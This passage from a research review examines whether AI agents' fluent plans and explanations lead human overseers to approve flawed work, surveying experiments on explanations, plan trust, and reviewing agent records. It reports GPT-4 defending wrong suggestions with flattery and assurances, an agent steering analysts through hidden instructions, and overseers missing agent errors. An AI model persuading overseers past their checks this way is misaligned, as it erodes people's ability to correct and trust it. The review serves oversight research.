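Newby-Clark and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to this. They asked 109 students to describe how and when they would complete an assignment. The students then had to imagine that this scenario "did not occur" as described and write a different one, then imagine that neither had occurred and write a third. Finally, they predicted when they would really finish.

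The students' final predictions stayed close to their first scenarios. On average, they finished 1.9 days before the deadline in the first scenario, 0.9 days before it in the third, and 1.7 days before it in their final prediction. They actually finished 1.0 day before it. The third scenario was therefore about right on average, but the students had rated it much less plausible than the first, at 3 out of 10 compared with 8.

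A real premortem might do better, because people imagine a failure, not just a different course of events, and usually do it as a group. It could also lead people to improve the plan, even if their estimates stay the same. But Newby-Clark and colleagues found no sign that pessimistic scenarios helped students finish sooner. So this research gives no reason to think that a premortem makes predictions more accurate, and it doesn't show that confidence falls either. Collins warns that premortems could harm some forecasters, as Tetlock's exercise harmed the foxes.

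### Considering alternatives

Asking people to consider several possible futures has had mixed results. Reviewing earlier research, Newby-Clark and colleagues noticed that alternative scenarios tended to lower people's confidence when they wrote the scenarios themselves, but raise it when researchers supplied them. If this pattern holds for plans, an agent that adds three alternative scenarios to its proposal could make an overseer more confident, whereas having to think of three alternatives would make the overseer less confident.

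Lower confidence is useful if people were overconfident, but it doesn't mean that their best guess has improved. Of the few studies that measured the accuracy of predictions, one found that alternative scenarios made them less accurate, and others found no difference. Newby-Clark and colleagues count the experiment with the computer assignment as a success, but it reduced the bias in predictions without reducing the average size of the errors.

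The best results come from a forecasting tournament that Tetlock later helped to run. *Better forecasting* describes how some forecasters were trained in probabilistic reasoning and others in developing scenarios, for less than an hour a year. The scenario training covered best and worst cases, but it also taught people to question their assumptions and check that their probabilities added up to 100%. Collins considers this a rare case in which training people to overcome biases improved their forecasts. In a class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock put the improvement from about an hour of training at roughly 10%. The forecasters learned several things at once, so considering alternatives may not be what helped them. But checking that probabilities add up to 100% directly addresses the error that the political experts had made.

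### Judging someone else's plan

An overseer usually judges a plan that someone else will carry out, and people are less optimistic about other people's plans than about their own. Buehler and colleagues showed 123 new students information about someone who had done the computer assignment, including that person's own prediction. These observers predicted an average of 8.5 days, while the people doing the assignment had predicted 5.5 and taken 6.8. Observers were also about four times as likely to mention possible problems. But they were too pessimistic, and their predictions were no more accurate overall than those of the people doing the assignment.

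Some observers saw only the other person's thoughts and plans, and others saw only that person's record with similar assignments. Those who saw the plans predicted 8.0 days and those who saw the record predicted 8.8, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It is mildly reassuring that reading a plan did not make the observers as optimistic as its author.

Newby-Clark and colleagues got a more worrying result when they showed the tax-return scenarios to other students. Each observer read one scenario, and it strongly influenced their prediction even though they had also read the instructions telling the writer to describe everything going as well, or as poorly, as possible. Observers who read an optimistic scenario predicted that the writer would finish 20 days before the deadline, but the writers actually finished an average of 11 days before it. Observers who read a pessimistic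 scenario predicted 6 days, when the actual average was 13.

This study is probably the closest that research on planning comes to an overseer reading an agent's proposal. Every optimistic scenario ended with the writer posting the form on 2 April, and every pessimistic one ended on 30 April. The observers may have stayed too close to those dates, so the study doesn't show that causal links made the scenarios persuasive. But an agent's plan also tends to include an expected finish time, so the result may still apply to it.

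The two experiments with observers may have had different results because the observers read different amounts of detail. The people doing the computer assignment had written only one or two thoughts, while the tax writers had written a whole scenario. If that is the reason, an overseer might stay sceptical of a brief outline but lose that scepticism when reading a full account. The tasks also differed, so this is only a possibility.

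About a quarter of the observers in the computer experiment mentioned the other person's character, which would include any tendency to procrastinate. People don't expect a software agent to put off a migration, so overseers may lack one of the reasons people have for doubting each other's plans. Overseers also often want the plan to succeed. A manager who has promised the sales team a new database may read the agent's plan more like its author than like a neutral observer, and pay little attention to the section on risks.

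Picturing someone else doing the work can help people gain distance from a plan. A student blog at Colby College describes a 2012 study by Buehler and others in which people who did this considered more potential setbacks. Discussing the plan with colleagues may have the opposite effect. *Collaborative planning and prediction* reports that groups made more optimistic predictions about their joint projects after discussion than their members had made alone, because talking led them to focus even more on how they would succeed. A team reviewing an agent's plan could avoid some of this added optimism by having each member write down an estimate before the meeting.

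## Do an AI's written reasons raise agreement more than accuracy?

The observers in the planning experiments read scenarios that other students had written, whereas an overseer reads text from a language model, which can justify a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. Researchers usually study the effect of such justifications by showing people an AI's answer to a question, with or without its reasons, and recording whether they adopt it. Hardly any of the questions concern plans, but many have known answers, so the researchers can count how often people adopt the AI's wrong answers.

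### Following right and wrong answers

Ideally, an AI's reasons would lead people to follow it more when it is right and less when it is wrong. A person's accuracy doesn't measure this directly. Suppose that a question has two possible answers and the AI is right with probability a. If a person follows a share r of its right answers and a share w of its wrong ones, then

accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − w).

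If an AI is right 70% of the time, and a person follows 85% of its right answers and 65% of its wrong ones, the person's accuracy is 70%. If written reasons raise both shares by 10 percentage points, the person's accuracy rises to 74% because they agree more often with an AI that is usually right, although they are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Someone who always agreed with the AI would be right 70% of the time and catch none of its mistakes.

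Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested 320 people recruited online. Participants read a short table of facts about a student or an adult and predicted whether the student would pass a course or whether the adult earned more than about $108,000 a year. All saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Some saw only the prediction, while others also saw a neutral explanation, a persuasive one, or one written in "a propaganda and logical fallacies style". One of these described a woman as "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph". Each participant made 20 judgments and learned after each one whether it was right.

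Neutral explanations produced the clearest rise in reliance on the AI (p = 0.03, compared with the AI's prediction alone), although the researchers had expected more persuasive explanations to make people follow the AI more and judge less accurately. The rise for persuasive explanations was not statistically significant, and propaganda produced no clear rise, perhaps because people found it unconvincing. The effect was small, with the type of explanation accounting for only about 3% of the variation in reliance after controlling for the task. Neither accuracy (p = 0.44) nor the match between people's confidence and their accuracy differed detectably between the groups.

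The plainest explanations had the most effect, which matters for an overseer. Someone on guard against salesmanship might relax when reading a sober, orderly account of a database migration, and most agents write in that style.

An unplanned analysis suggests why relying more on the AI did not make people more accurate. People who saw only the predictions followed the right ones more often than the wrong ones. Explanations raised reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, so people seemed worse at telling the two apart. Consistent with this, about 30% of people beat the AI's own accuracy with the prediction alone or a neutral explanation, compared with about 23% with the two persuasive kinds, but this difference was not significant. Both results need a new experiment to confirm them.

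The explanations in this study could draw only on facts that the participants already had. An agent that has spent ten minutes reading a company's files may know things that the overseer doesn't, and it can include some of them in its reasons. The study therefore shows the effect of fluent reasons that add little new information. This is close to the situation in the hypothesis, but some real plans differ.

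A convincing explanation doesn't always produce agreement. Marusich and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Martens and others, who turned technical explanations of a model's predictions into stories. General users found the stories more convincing than the technical versions in at least 90% of cases. The stories greatly improved users' understanding of the model's reasoning but had no effect on whether they agreed with its decisions.

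### Visual puzzles and logic questions

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that the same general kind of explanation can help with one task and fail with another. They ran three experiments with university students, mostly in science and engineering, and paid them for each correct answer.

The first experiment used grids of shapes with one shape missing. Twenty-seven students answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's choice, and a third time after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a written rationale or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when students saw the AI's choice, then fell to 48.8% when they saw the explanation. Average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.66 alone, 3.61 after the AI's choice, and 3.81 after the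 explanation. So the explanation made students slightly more confident but no more accurate. These averages combine the written rationales with the heatmaps, so they are only partial evidence about written reasons.

When the AI disagreed with a student's first answer, the students least confident in that answer switched to the AI's 82% of the time, and the most confident switched 36% of the time. An overseer who forms a view of a migration before reading the agent's plan might likewise be less swayed by the plan, though this only helps when the agent is wrong.

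In the second experiment, 100 students in five groups each attempted ten harder puzzles. One group worked alone and got 24.6% right. The other four groups saw the AI's answers, six right and four wrong, and averaged between 53.5% and 60.5%. One of these groups also saw written explanations, and another saw the probability the AI gave each possible answer. The third experiment gave 80 students ten questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, again with an AI that got six out of ten right. In the table, "recovery" means rejecting a wrong AI answer and choosing the correct one.

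| Task | What students saw with the AI's answer | Agreement when AI was right | Recovery when AI was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | AI's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual puzzles | Probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic questions | Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic questions | AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Logic questions | Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
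| Logic questions | Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the visual puzzles, students shown explanations recovered from 13 of the AI's 80 wrong answers, and students shown probabilities recovered from 30. The test across all four AI groups fell just short of significance (p = 0.055), and each group had only 20 students. The explanation and probability groups also saw predictions from different models on separately chosen puzzles, so some of the gap could come from the models or the puzzles.

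The researchers became more cautious about this result. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), they first called the paper "The Persuasion Paradox" and wrote that fluent explanations systematically increase confidence and reliance. In August 2026 they changed the title and concluded that no single kind of support works best everywhere. The results on the logic questions justify the change, because the AI's explanations helped students accept more of its right answers and correct more of its wrong ones. Students who saw the explanations were the only group to score above the AI's own 60%.

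Even so, the students with explanations failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes on the logic questions. The paper gives identical test statistics for recovery and accuracy, which looks like a copying error, so the significance of the recovery result is somewhat doubtful. The accuracy advantage is more reliable because separate comparisons with each of the other groups support it.

Recovery is a demanding measure because a student might realise that the AI's answer to a visual puzzle was wrong and still not find the right one among the eight choices. An overseer who doubts a plan can reject it without writing a better one, so these figures may understate how good people are at oversight.

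The students' ratings of their own understanding were a poor guide to their performance. Those who read explanations of the visual puzzles rated their understanding at 4.1 out of 5, close to the 4.4 from those who read explanations of the logic questions. Yet the first group corrected about one in six of the AI's mistakes, while the second corrected almost half.

### Can the reader check the reasoning?

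Cohen and colleagues suggest that the form of the explanation may account for the contrast. A logic question and its explanation are both made of words, so a student who reads that an argument confuses correlation with cause can check the argument for that mistake. An explanation of a visual puzzle describes shapes in words, which the student has to turn back into shapes before comparing them with the grid.

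This fits an earlier account of when people check an AI's answers. In five studies with 731 people, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) asked participants to solve mazes with help from a simulated AI. According to SmarterArticles, people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against the benefit, and how much they over-relied on the AI depended on how hard the task and the explanation were and how much money was at stake. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* gives an example from a reading test. People could check the AI by reading the passage themselves or by studying its summary and explanation. Both were equally hard, and Vasconcelos was not surprised that people just accepted the AI's answer.

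This account doesn't easily explain the results for the expert explanations. They were also in words and covered the same logic questions, so students should have found them about as easy to check. But students who read them got 55.5% right, compared with 72.5% for those who read the AI's. One possible reason is that the AI wrote a sentence or two about each of the four answers, while for the visual puzzles it defended only the answer it chose. Comments on every option can help readers reach a different conclusion, much as hearing both sides of a legal case helped Brenner's students. The AI's comments may also have been better written or more informative than the experts', which came from a commercial study guide and were at most two sentences long.

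The quality of the AI's probabilities may also have differed between the logic questions and the visual puzzles. On the logic questions, the AI often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer, so the probabilities did little to alert students to errors. On the visual puzzles, the probabilities were more spread out. The comparison between written reasons and probabilities therefore depends partly on how well the AI's probabilities matched its accuracy. A later section covers whether overseers judge better when they put a number on each step themselves.

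The two tasks differ in too many ways for the experiments to show that explanations are useful because people can check them. Explanations also don't always help with logic questions. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bo and others that also used the LSAT. When the AI was as likely to be wrong as right, people working with it were 4% less accurate than the AI alone.

If checking does matter, claims in the same plan need different kinds of checking. An overseer can confirm just by reading the migration plan that it tests the backup before converting the tables. Someone has to look up or test whether the new database accepts the old date format. Nobody can confirm on Thursday that the copying will finish by Saturday night. A causal narrative can combine these claims in one paragraph, and an overseer who has verified the first might feel that they have verified all three.

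### The length of an explanation

Part of an explanation's influence may come from its length. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, asked people to judge whether a language model's answers were right. People tended to overestimate the model's accuracy when they read its usual explanations. Longer explanations increased their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to reflect the model's confidence reduced the overestimate and helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

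This result is fairly close to the hypothesis about plans, because the added text raised people's estimates without a matching rise in the success rate. But it concerns short factual questions, and longer text isn't always more causally connected. If the result carries over to plans, an agent could make its migration plan more convincing by describing the same six steps in 600 words when 200 would be enough.

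Length probably doesn't explain the results of Marusich and colleagues, whose three kinds of explanation had similar average word counts. They also cite research showing that instructions to be persuasive usually change how much a model writes, and that limiting the length can make the text less persuasive. An experiment on causal narratives would need to control for length, or researchers might attribute to the causal links an effect that any additional paragraph would have had.

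Researchers asked a similar question before language models could write explanations. Some machine-learning systems produce rules, such as "if a mushroom smells foul, it is poisonous", and designers generally assumed that people prefer shorter ones. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2020), in *On cognitive preferences and the plausibility of rule-based models*, collected about 3,000 judgments from online workers and found no strong preference for short rules and a weak preference for longer ones in some subject areas.

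They discussed the conjunction fallacy as a possible cause of the preference for longer rules, but that preference need not be a mistake. "If a mushroom smells foul and has a ring on its stem, it is poisonous" covers fewer mushrooms than a rule that mentions only the smell, and may be right more often about the ones it covers. The extra condition only limits when the prediction applies, unlike an extra required step in a plan, which can make the plan less likely to succeed.

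### Experts and volunteers screening proposals

Professionals might be harder to sway than students and online volunteers. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, reports a field experiment at MIT Solve, an organisation that runs competitions for social projects. In the experiment, 72 experts and 156 non-expert community screeners decided whether to pass or reject 48 real proposals for improving access to healthcare. They made some decisions without AI, some with a recommendation from the language model GPT-4, and some with the same recommendation and a written rationale. The researchers randomly assigned each screener to two of these three conditions.

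The latest version of the work compares the screeners' decisions with those of an independent expert panel. According to the abstract for a November 2026 talk at the research group TECHNIS, recommendations alone improved the quality of decisions, but recommendations with written reasons did not, even though people complied with them more. The screeners were especially ready to follow reasons for rejecting a proposal, so they rejected substantially more proposals that the panel thought should go forward.

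It is less clear how much the reasons increase compliance. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an article by the consultancy Okoone, reports that screeners agreed with the AI about 75% of the time whether or not it gave reasons. Screeners working without AI made the same decision as the AI 54% of the time. If these figures are right, most of the rise in agreement came from the recommendation itself. The reasons mainly changed which recommendations screeners followed, making them agree more with rejections and perhaps a little less with passes.

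The findings have also changed between versions. An earlier abstract, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), reported that screening with either kind of AI help did better than unaided screening, and that written reasons added no further benefit. In the latest version, the reasons seem to cancel the benefit of the recommendation. The safer conclusion is that the reasons did not improve decisions, since this holds in both versions.

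The 2025 abstract contains unusually direct evidence about coherence. Screeners were more likely to agree with the AI when its rationale was persuasive and its comments on different criteria were consistent with each other. The researchers concluded that people use a narrative's coherence as a shortcut when deciding. Coherence doesn't seem to have been a good guide here, since the screeners who read the rationales didn't make better decisions than the others. It could still be a reasonable shortcut in principle, because a proposal with one deep flaw may well fail on several criteria for related reasons.

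According to the earliest version, screeners followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when it gave reasons on subjective criteria, which rely on personal judgment and leave less to check. The reasons made no significant difference on objective criteria, which concern measurable facts. When the AI rejected a proposal on objective grounds, screeners who clicked around more were more likely to overrule the AI, especially if they had a rationale to read. They may have checked the rationale and found it wrong, or doubted the AI from the start and looked for support for their doubts.

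The effects were similar for experts and community screeners, but "expert" here meant someone with ties to MIT Solve, such as an employee, sponsor or reviewer, and not necessarily a health specialist.

The experiment is good evidence that written reasons can lead experienced people to check less, but weaker evidence that they would make an overseer approve a bad plan. GPT-4 was commenting on proposals that other people had written, while an agent defends its own. GPT-4's reasons also had the most influence when they argued for rejection, which is the cautious choice for a screener with many more proposals to read. An overseer who needs a new database by Monday may find it easier to approve, though a critical report on the migration might still sway that overseer more than the agent's case for it.

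### Asking the AI to defend its answer

An overseer who has doubts can question the agent. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* reports on a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who questioned GPT-4 in this way while analysing a fictitious company's clothing brands to recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the tactics in the model's replies.

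When the consultants asked GPT-4 to justify its suggestion, it usually produced more statistics to support its original conclusion. If they persisted, its replies contained apologies, praise for their questions and assurances that it had been careful, but the conclusion stayed the same. Further challenges brought a wider mix of arguments about its credibility, its logic and its partnership with the user. GPT-4 defended its suggestion in these ways even when the suggestion was wrong.

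GPT-4 would produce a defence whether its suggestion was right or wrong, so the consultants could learn little from it. Defending an answer is not a fault in itself, since a good engineer will also respond to doubts about a sound plan with more evidence.

The study documents the model's behaviour better than its effect on the consultants, and newer models may respond differently. The researchers' practical advice doesn't depend on the size of that effect. They recommend checking facts outside the conversation and asking the model for a neutral, academic answer instead of a confident narrative. The first suggestion seems sound, but the second is doubtful because neutral explanations increased participants' reliance most clearly in the study by Marusich and colleagues.

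### Analysts and an agent with a random preference

In October 2026, Anthropic published *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a trial in which people worked alongside an agent for about an hour, as many overseers do. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what difference an intervention makes. Their task was to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative with Claude Code and recommend whether it should expand or end an advice service for its members.

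The analysis involved four decisions, each with two defensible options. One was whether to measure productivity by crop per hectare or per dollar spent (Turner, *AI advice and expert judgment*, 2026). Unknown to the analysts, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each decision. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for its assigned option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data clearly went against it (KIberblick, *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, 2026).

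The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, when 50% would be expected if the agent had no influence. Analysts who had taken a side before the agent gave its view were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if it disagreed with them than if it agreed.

None of this shows that the analysts made mistakes, because both options were defensible. Accepting a competent colleague's preference on a close call is often sensible and saves time. The agent may even have improved their work. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that 6% of the analyses done with the agent had serious flaws, compared with 55% of those done without it. However, assignment to the agent may not have been random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

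The trial also can't separate the effect of the agent's reasons from the rest of its influence. It compared an agent that argued for one option with an agent that argued for the other, and had no group in which the agent stated a preference without arguing for it. The agent was also doing the programming, so going along with it may have been easiest. Herdagdelen and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have been persuaded or may have just gone along. The researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started, but this is a smaller concern because a flexible choice of analysis is unlikely to produce a 72-point effect.

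The agent's direct influence on the final recommendation was smaller. Its randomly assigned preference shifted the analysts' choices by 17 points, which was not quite significant (p = 0.069). But the four earlier decisions affected the estimate on which the recommendation depended. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's assigned preferences alone predicted 82% of the recommendations correctly, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

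The same thing could happen with a plan. An overseer might think hard about whether to approve the migration after already accepting the agent's view of which records count as duplicates, how many mismatches are tolerable and what "working" means. Each of the agent's choices could be reasonable, and together they could determine whether the plan appears to succeed.

Most of the analysts remembered their decisions accurately, and more than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. A company that asks overseers to write down why they approved a plan might therefore get back the agent's reasons, with no sign of their source.

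## Can reviewers tell a good AI plan from a bad one?

Approving a plan that cannot work is clearly a mistake, unlike the analysts' choices in Anthropic's trial. In several studies, people reviewed plans, or records of an agent's work, in which the researchers knew where the faults were. Such studies can measure discrimination, the ability to tell sound plans from faulty ones. An overseer who approves 90% of plans may be doing a good job or a terrible one, depending on which 10% they reject.

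### Trust in sound and flawed plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an online study in which people used an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulation. The results cover 248 of the 347 people recruited, excluding those who failed attention checks and a few outliers. The agent, which ran on the language model GPT-3.5, wrote a numbered plan for each task, then turned each main step into an action. Three of the plans were sound and three had a flaw. Participants answered yes or no when asked whether they trusted that carrying out the plan would give a correct outcome.

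Of the 248 participants, 127 could not change the plans. Of these, 63 left the agent to carry out the plan alone, and 64 could correct its actions as it worked. Depending on the task and the group, between 79% and 97% of them trusted the flawed plans, and between 81% and 97% trusted the sound ones. Averaged over tasks and groups, trust was 87% for both kinds of plan.

A judgment counted as right if someone trusted a sound plan or distrusted a flawed one. These participants were right about half of the time, which is also what they would have scored by trusting every plan. Across the whole study, the correlation between a plan's quality and people's trust in it was only 0.056.

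This is more surprising because all three flawed plans were for tasks that people in a pilot study had thought relatively risky: exchanging currency, paying off a credit card and booking a television repair. People who saw more risk in a task tended to trust its plan less, so the flawed plans should have had lower trust for that reason alone.

A careful reader might still have missed the flaws, however. In the currency task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 US dollars. The plan put both transactions under one main step, but the software could take only one action per step, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. The plan made sense in English, and participants could spot the formatting flaw only if they remembered a rule from the tutorial.

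The other two flaws were more about content. The credit card plan left out a step to find the full card number, even though the user had given only the last five digits. The repair plan ended with an extra step to notify the customer, which matched none of the agent's available actions. In He and colleagues' example, the agent submitted the repair request twice.

The scoring also didn't match the question, because the researchers asked participants about the outcome but marked them on the quality of the plan. The table shows how far the two diverged for the 63 people who controlled neither the plan nor its execution.

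| Task | Plan | People who trusted the plan | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay credit card | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book TV repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | Sound | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | Sound | 87% | 98% |
| Plan trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% |

People who trusted the credit card plan were usually right about what would happen, but the study counts them as wrong. It counts those who trusted the Japan plan as right, even though the agent nearly always failed, typically because it chose an itinerary that didn't match the request.

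Participants would not look much better if their answers were marked by whether the plans worked. On average, 87% of participants trusted a plan, and 54% of runs succeeded. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because someone who gives a plan a 0.6 chance of working could reasonably answer yes. But that can't justify 89% of people trusting a currency plan that never worked.

The trip to Japan also shows how little a plan can reveal about how well it will be carried out. Across the study, the agent failed in 235 of the 717 cases where it had a top-rated plan. Nearly all of these failures came from filling in a wrong detail or failing to produce a valid action, which nobody could have found by reading the plan. Similarly, an overseer of the database migration has to judge both whether the six steps are the right ones and how reliably this agent carries out such steps, and the plan is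 evidence mainly about the first.

Current agents are far more capable than GPT-3.5, so these success rates are out of date. He et al. suspect that people trusted the flawed plans because they had a clear, logical structure and covered most of what the user had asked for. Better models also write plans like that, so the result about readers may last longer. However, the study can't confirm the explanation, because all six plans had the same kind of structure. Some participants may not have read the plans. One complained that they were far too detailed and doubted that people needed to see them.

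### Letting people edit the plan

The remaining 121 participants could add, delete, split and rewrite steps before the agent started, and 104 of them changed at least one plan. The researchers had expected editing to make people more critical, much as debugging does. But participants who could edit were no more accurate in their trust than those who couldn't, and for the alarm plan they were slightly less accurate.

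Editing helped a little with the currency plan. Its average quality rose from 2.0 out of 5 to about 2.3, and between 10% and 13% of runs now succeeded. Fixing the plan required splitting the overloaded step in two, which most people didn't do. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

All three sound plans got worse on average, falling from a quality of 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8, depending on the task and the group. The damage was greatest for the alarm task, where success rates fell from 95% and 89% when people left the plan alone to 75% and 82% when they could edit it. Participants deleted steps 394 times, added them 183 times and split them 126 times. An overseer who finds a migration plan too thorough might likewise delete a seemingly redundant step that compares the copy with the original, and so fail to notice missing records.

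People who could edit were less confident in the plans than people who could not, but they were no better at telling which plans to doubt.

### Plans that readers can check for themselves

People may do better when a plan contains everything they need to check it. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 30 people puzzles in which a robot with two grippers has to move balls to particular rooms. A reader can follow such a plan line by line. For example, if the robot is in room 3, an instruction to move from room 1 to room 2 must be wrong.

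Participants saw two plans from GPT-4o, one correct and one incorrect, and earned a bonus for accepting the correct one and rejecting the other. On average, they judged 1.52 of the two plans correctly, or 76%, compared with 50% for guessing. They did much better than participants in the study of everyday tasks, although the people, the payments and the flaws all differed. Their 24% error rate is still rather high for small puzzles with no hidden information.

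Chen and colleagues also tested whether people trust a plan more after asking for a revision. In one version, participants chose one of two lines, and the model rewrote the plan from that line onwards. Their trust averaged 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.85 for the model without revisions, but they judged an average of only 1.38 of the two plans correctly, compared with 1.52. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have assumed the model would correct itself and so read the new plan less critically.

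This result would be important for plan approval, where reviewers routinely send plans back with comments, but the evidence for it is weak. Neither difference was statistically significant. The trust comparison was also uneven, because participants in the version without revisions learned whether the plan was right before giving their final ratings, and half the time it was wrong. Those who asked for a revision saw a new plan instead. The two trust ratings had been only 0.15 apart before this point, so much of the later gap could reflect learning that the plan was wrong rather than the revision.

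Explanations significantly raised the average number of correct judgments, to 1.76 out of 2. The researchers had written these explanations to state whether the plan was correct and, if not, what was wrong with it. An agent defending its own plan cannot offer that kind of explanation, because it doesn't have an answer key. Surprisingly, even with these explanations, participants wrongly accepted or rejected about one plan in eight. The explanations made no clear difference to trust in the planner.

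### Checking the record of an agent's work

Overseers can also review a record of the steps an agent took. The uncertainty is different because the agent has already finished, but overseers face a similar problem, since one step in a sensible series may have gone wrong.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had failed to find the child price and estimated it, and only three of those six participants noticed.

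The researchers then tried three ways of summarising the agent's work. A flowchart showed its actions in sequence, a short text gave the answer with links to evidence, and a specification listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants identified 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the specification. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the process had seemed reasonable, and one wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical."

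These results fit the hypothesis quite well. People missed the most errors with the flowchart, the display that most emphasised how one step led to the next. But each display came with its own set of tasks, so the flowchart's tasks may have been harder. Participants also took longer with the specification, and several found it confusing to judge an answer without seeing how the agent had reached it. A connected account may be necessary for understanding, even if it also encourages trust.

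For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full record in a new display. It marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and participants could click a requirement to see the evidence. They judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary record, and half the answers in each set were wrong. Accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% without it, a difference too small to mean much in a study this size. The counts in the table are calculated from the averages the researchers report.

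| | Ordinary record | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers identified | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |

The small gain in accuracy came entirely from participants accepting two more right answers. They found errors faster with the new display but did not find more errors.

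The confidence figures are more worrying. With the ordinary record, people were noticeably less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so their doubt was a useful sign that an answer might be wrong. With the new display, that difference disappeared. Each figure for wrong answers is based on only 11 judgments and has a wide margin of error, so the result needs to be tested in a larger study.

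The green ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers added them by hand, based on the agent's account of its work, so a requirement that the agent mistakenly reported as met also got a tick. A migration plan could have the same problem. A tick beside "backup tested" is only as reliable as the agent's report of the test, but it is easier to accept than a paragraph the overseer has to read.

### Confidence and hidden defects

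Programmers can run the code an agent gives them, which should make errors easier to find. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 36 people, who each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had a "silent" defect that the checks did not detect. The instructions warned that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

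Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was almost the same whether or not they had fixed the defect (4.3 versus 4.1 in the first half of the session, and 4.2 versus 3.9 in the second). The success rate varied far more, from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest.

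In 65 of the 71 cases, people did more than run the required checks, but they had difficulty knowing what to look for. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal this error, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

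Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got. Participants tested something relevant to the task's requirements in 40 cases and produced evidence of the defect in 35. They understood the evidence in 30 cases and fixed the defect in 26 of those. Two more fixes came from less targeted checks. Attempts failed most often at the first step, when participants made general checks without asking how this particular code might fail.

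Time spent and programming skill indicated success better than confidence did. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. The 16 participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other generally said they had checked more thoroughly on the one they fixed. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, while advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents was not linked to success.

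Seeing the agent fail may have made people more careful, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when they had completed one task with correct code in between. Only six people were in this last group, and the researchers treat the result as suggestive. If it is right, people overseeing an agent that usually succeeds will soon go back to trusting it after each failure they see.

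Participants also improved with feedback, fixing 28% of the silent defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, after they had learned which of their earlier solutions failed. Practice might explain part of the increase. An overseer who approves a plan often gets this feedback much later, or never learns that a step went wrong.

These participants were judging code, which either meets its requirements or doesn't. Someone reviewing a migration plan has no code to run and no output to inspect. The study suggests that overseers' stated confidence would be a poor guide to which approvals need another look. The time they spent reviewing would be a better guide, though people can read slowly without reading carefully.

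### How developers review agents at work

Laboratory participants lose little if they accept a bad answer. Professional developers have more at stake, but interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that they also rely on shortcuts, besides treating a good plan as a sign of good work.

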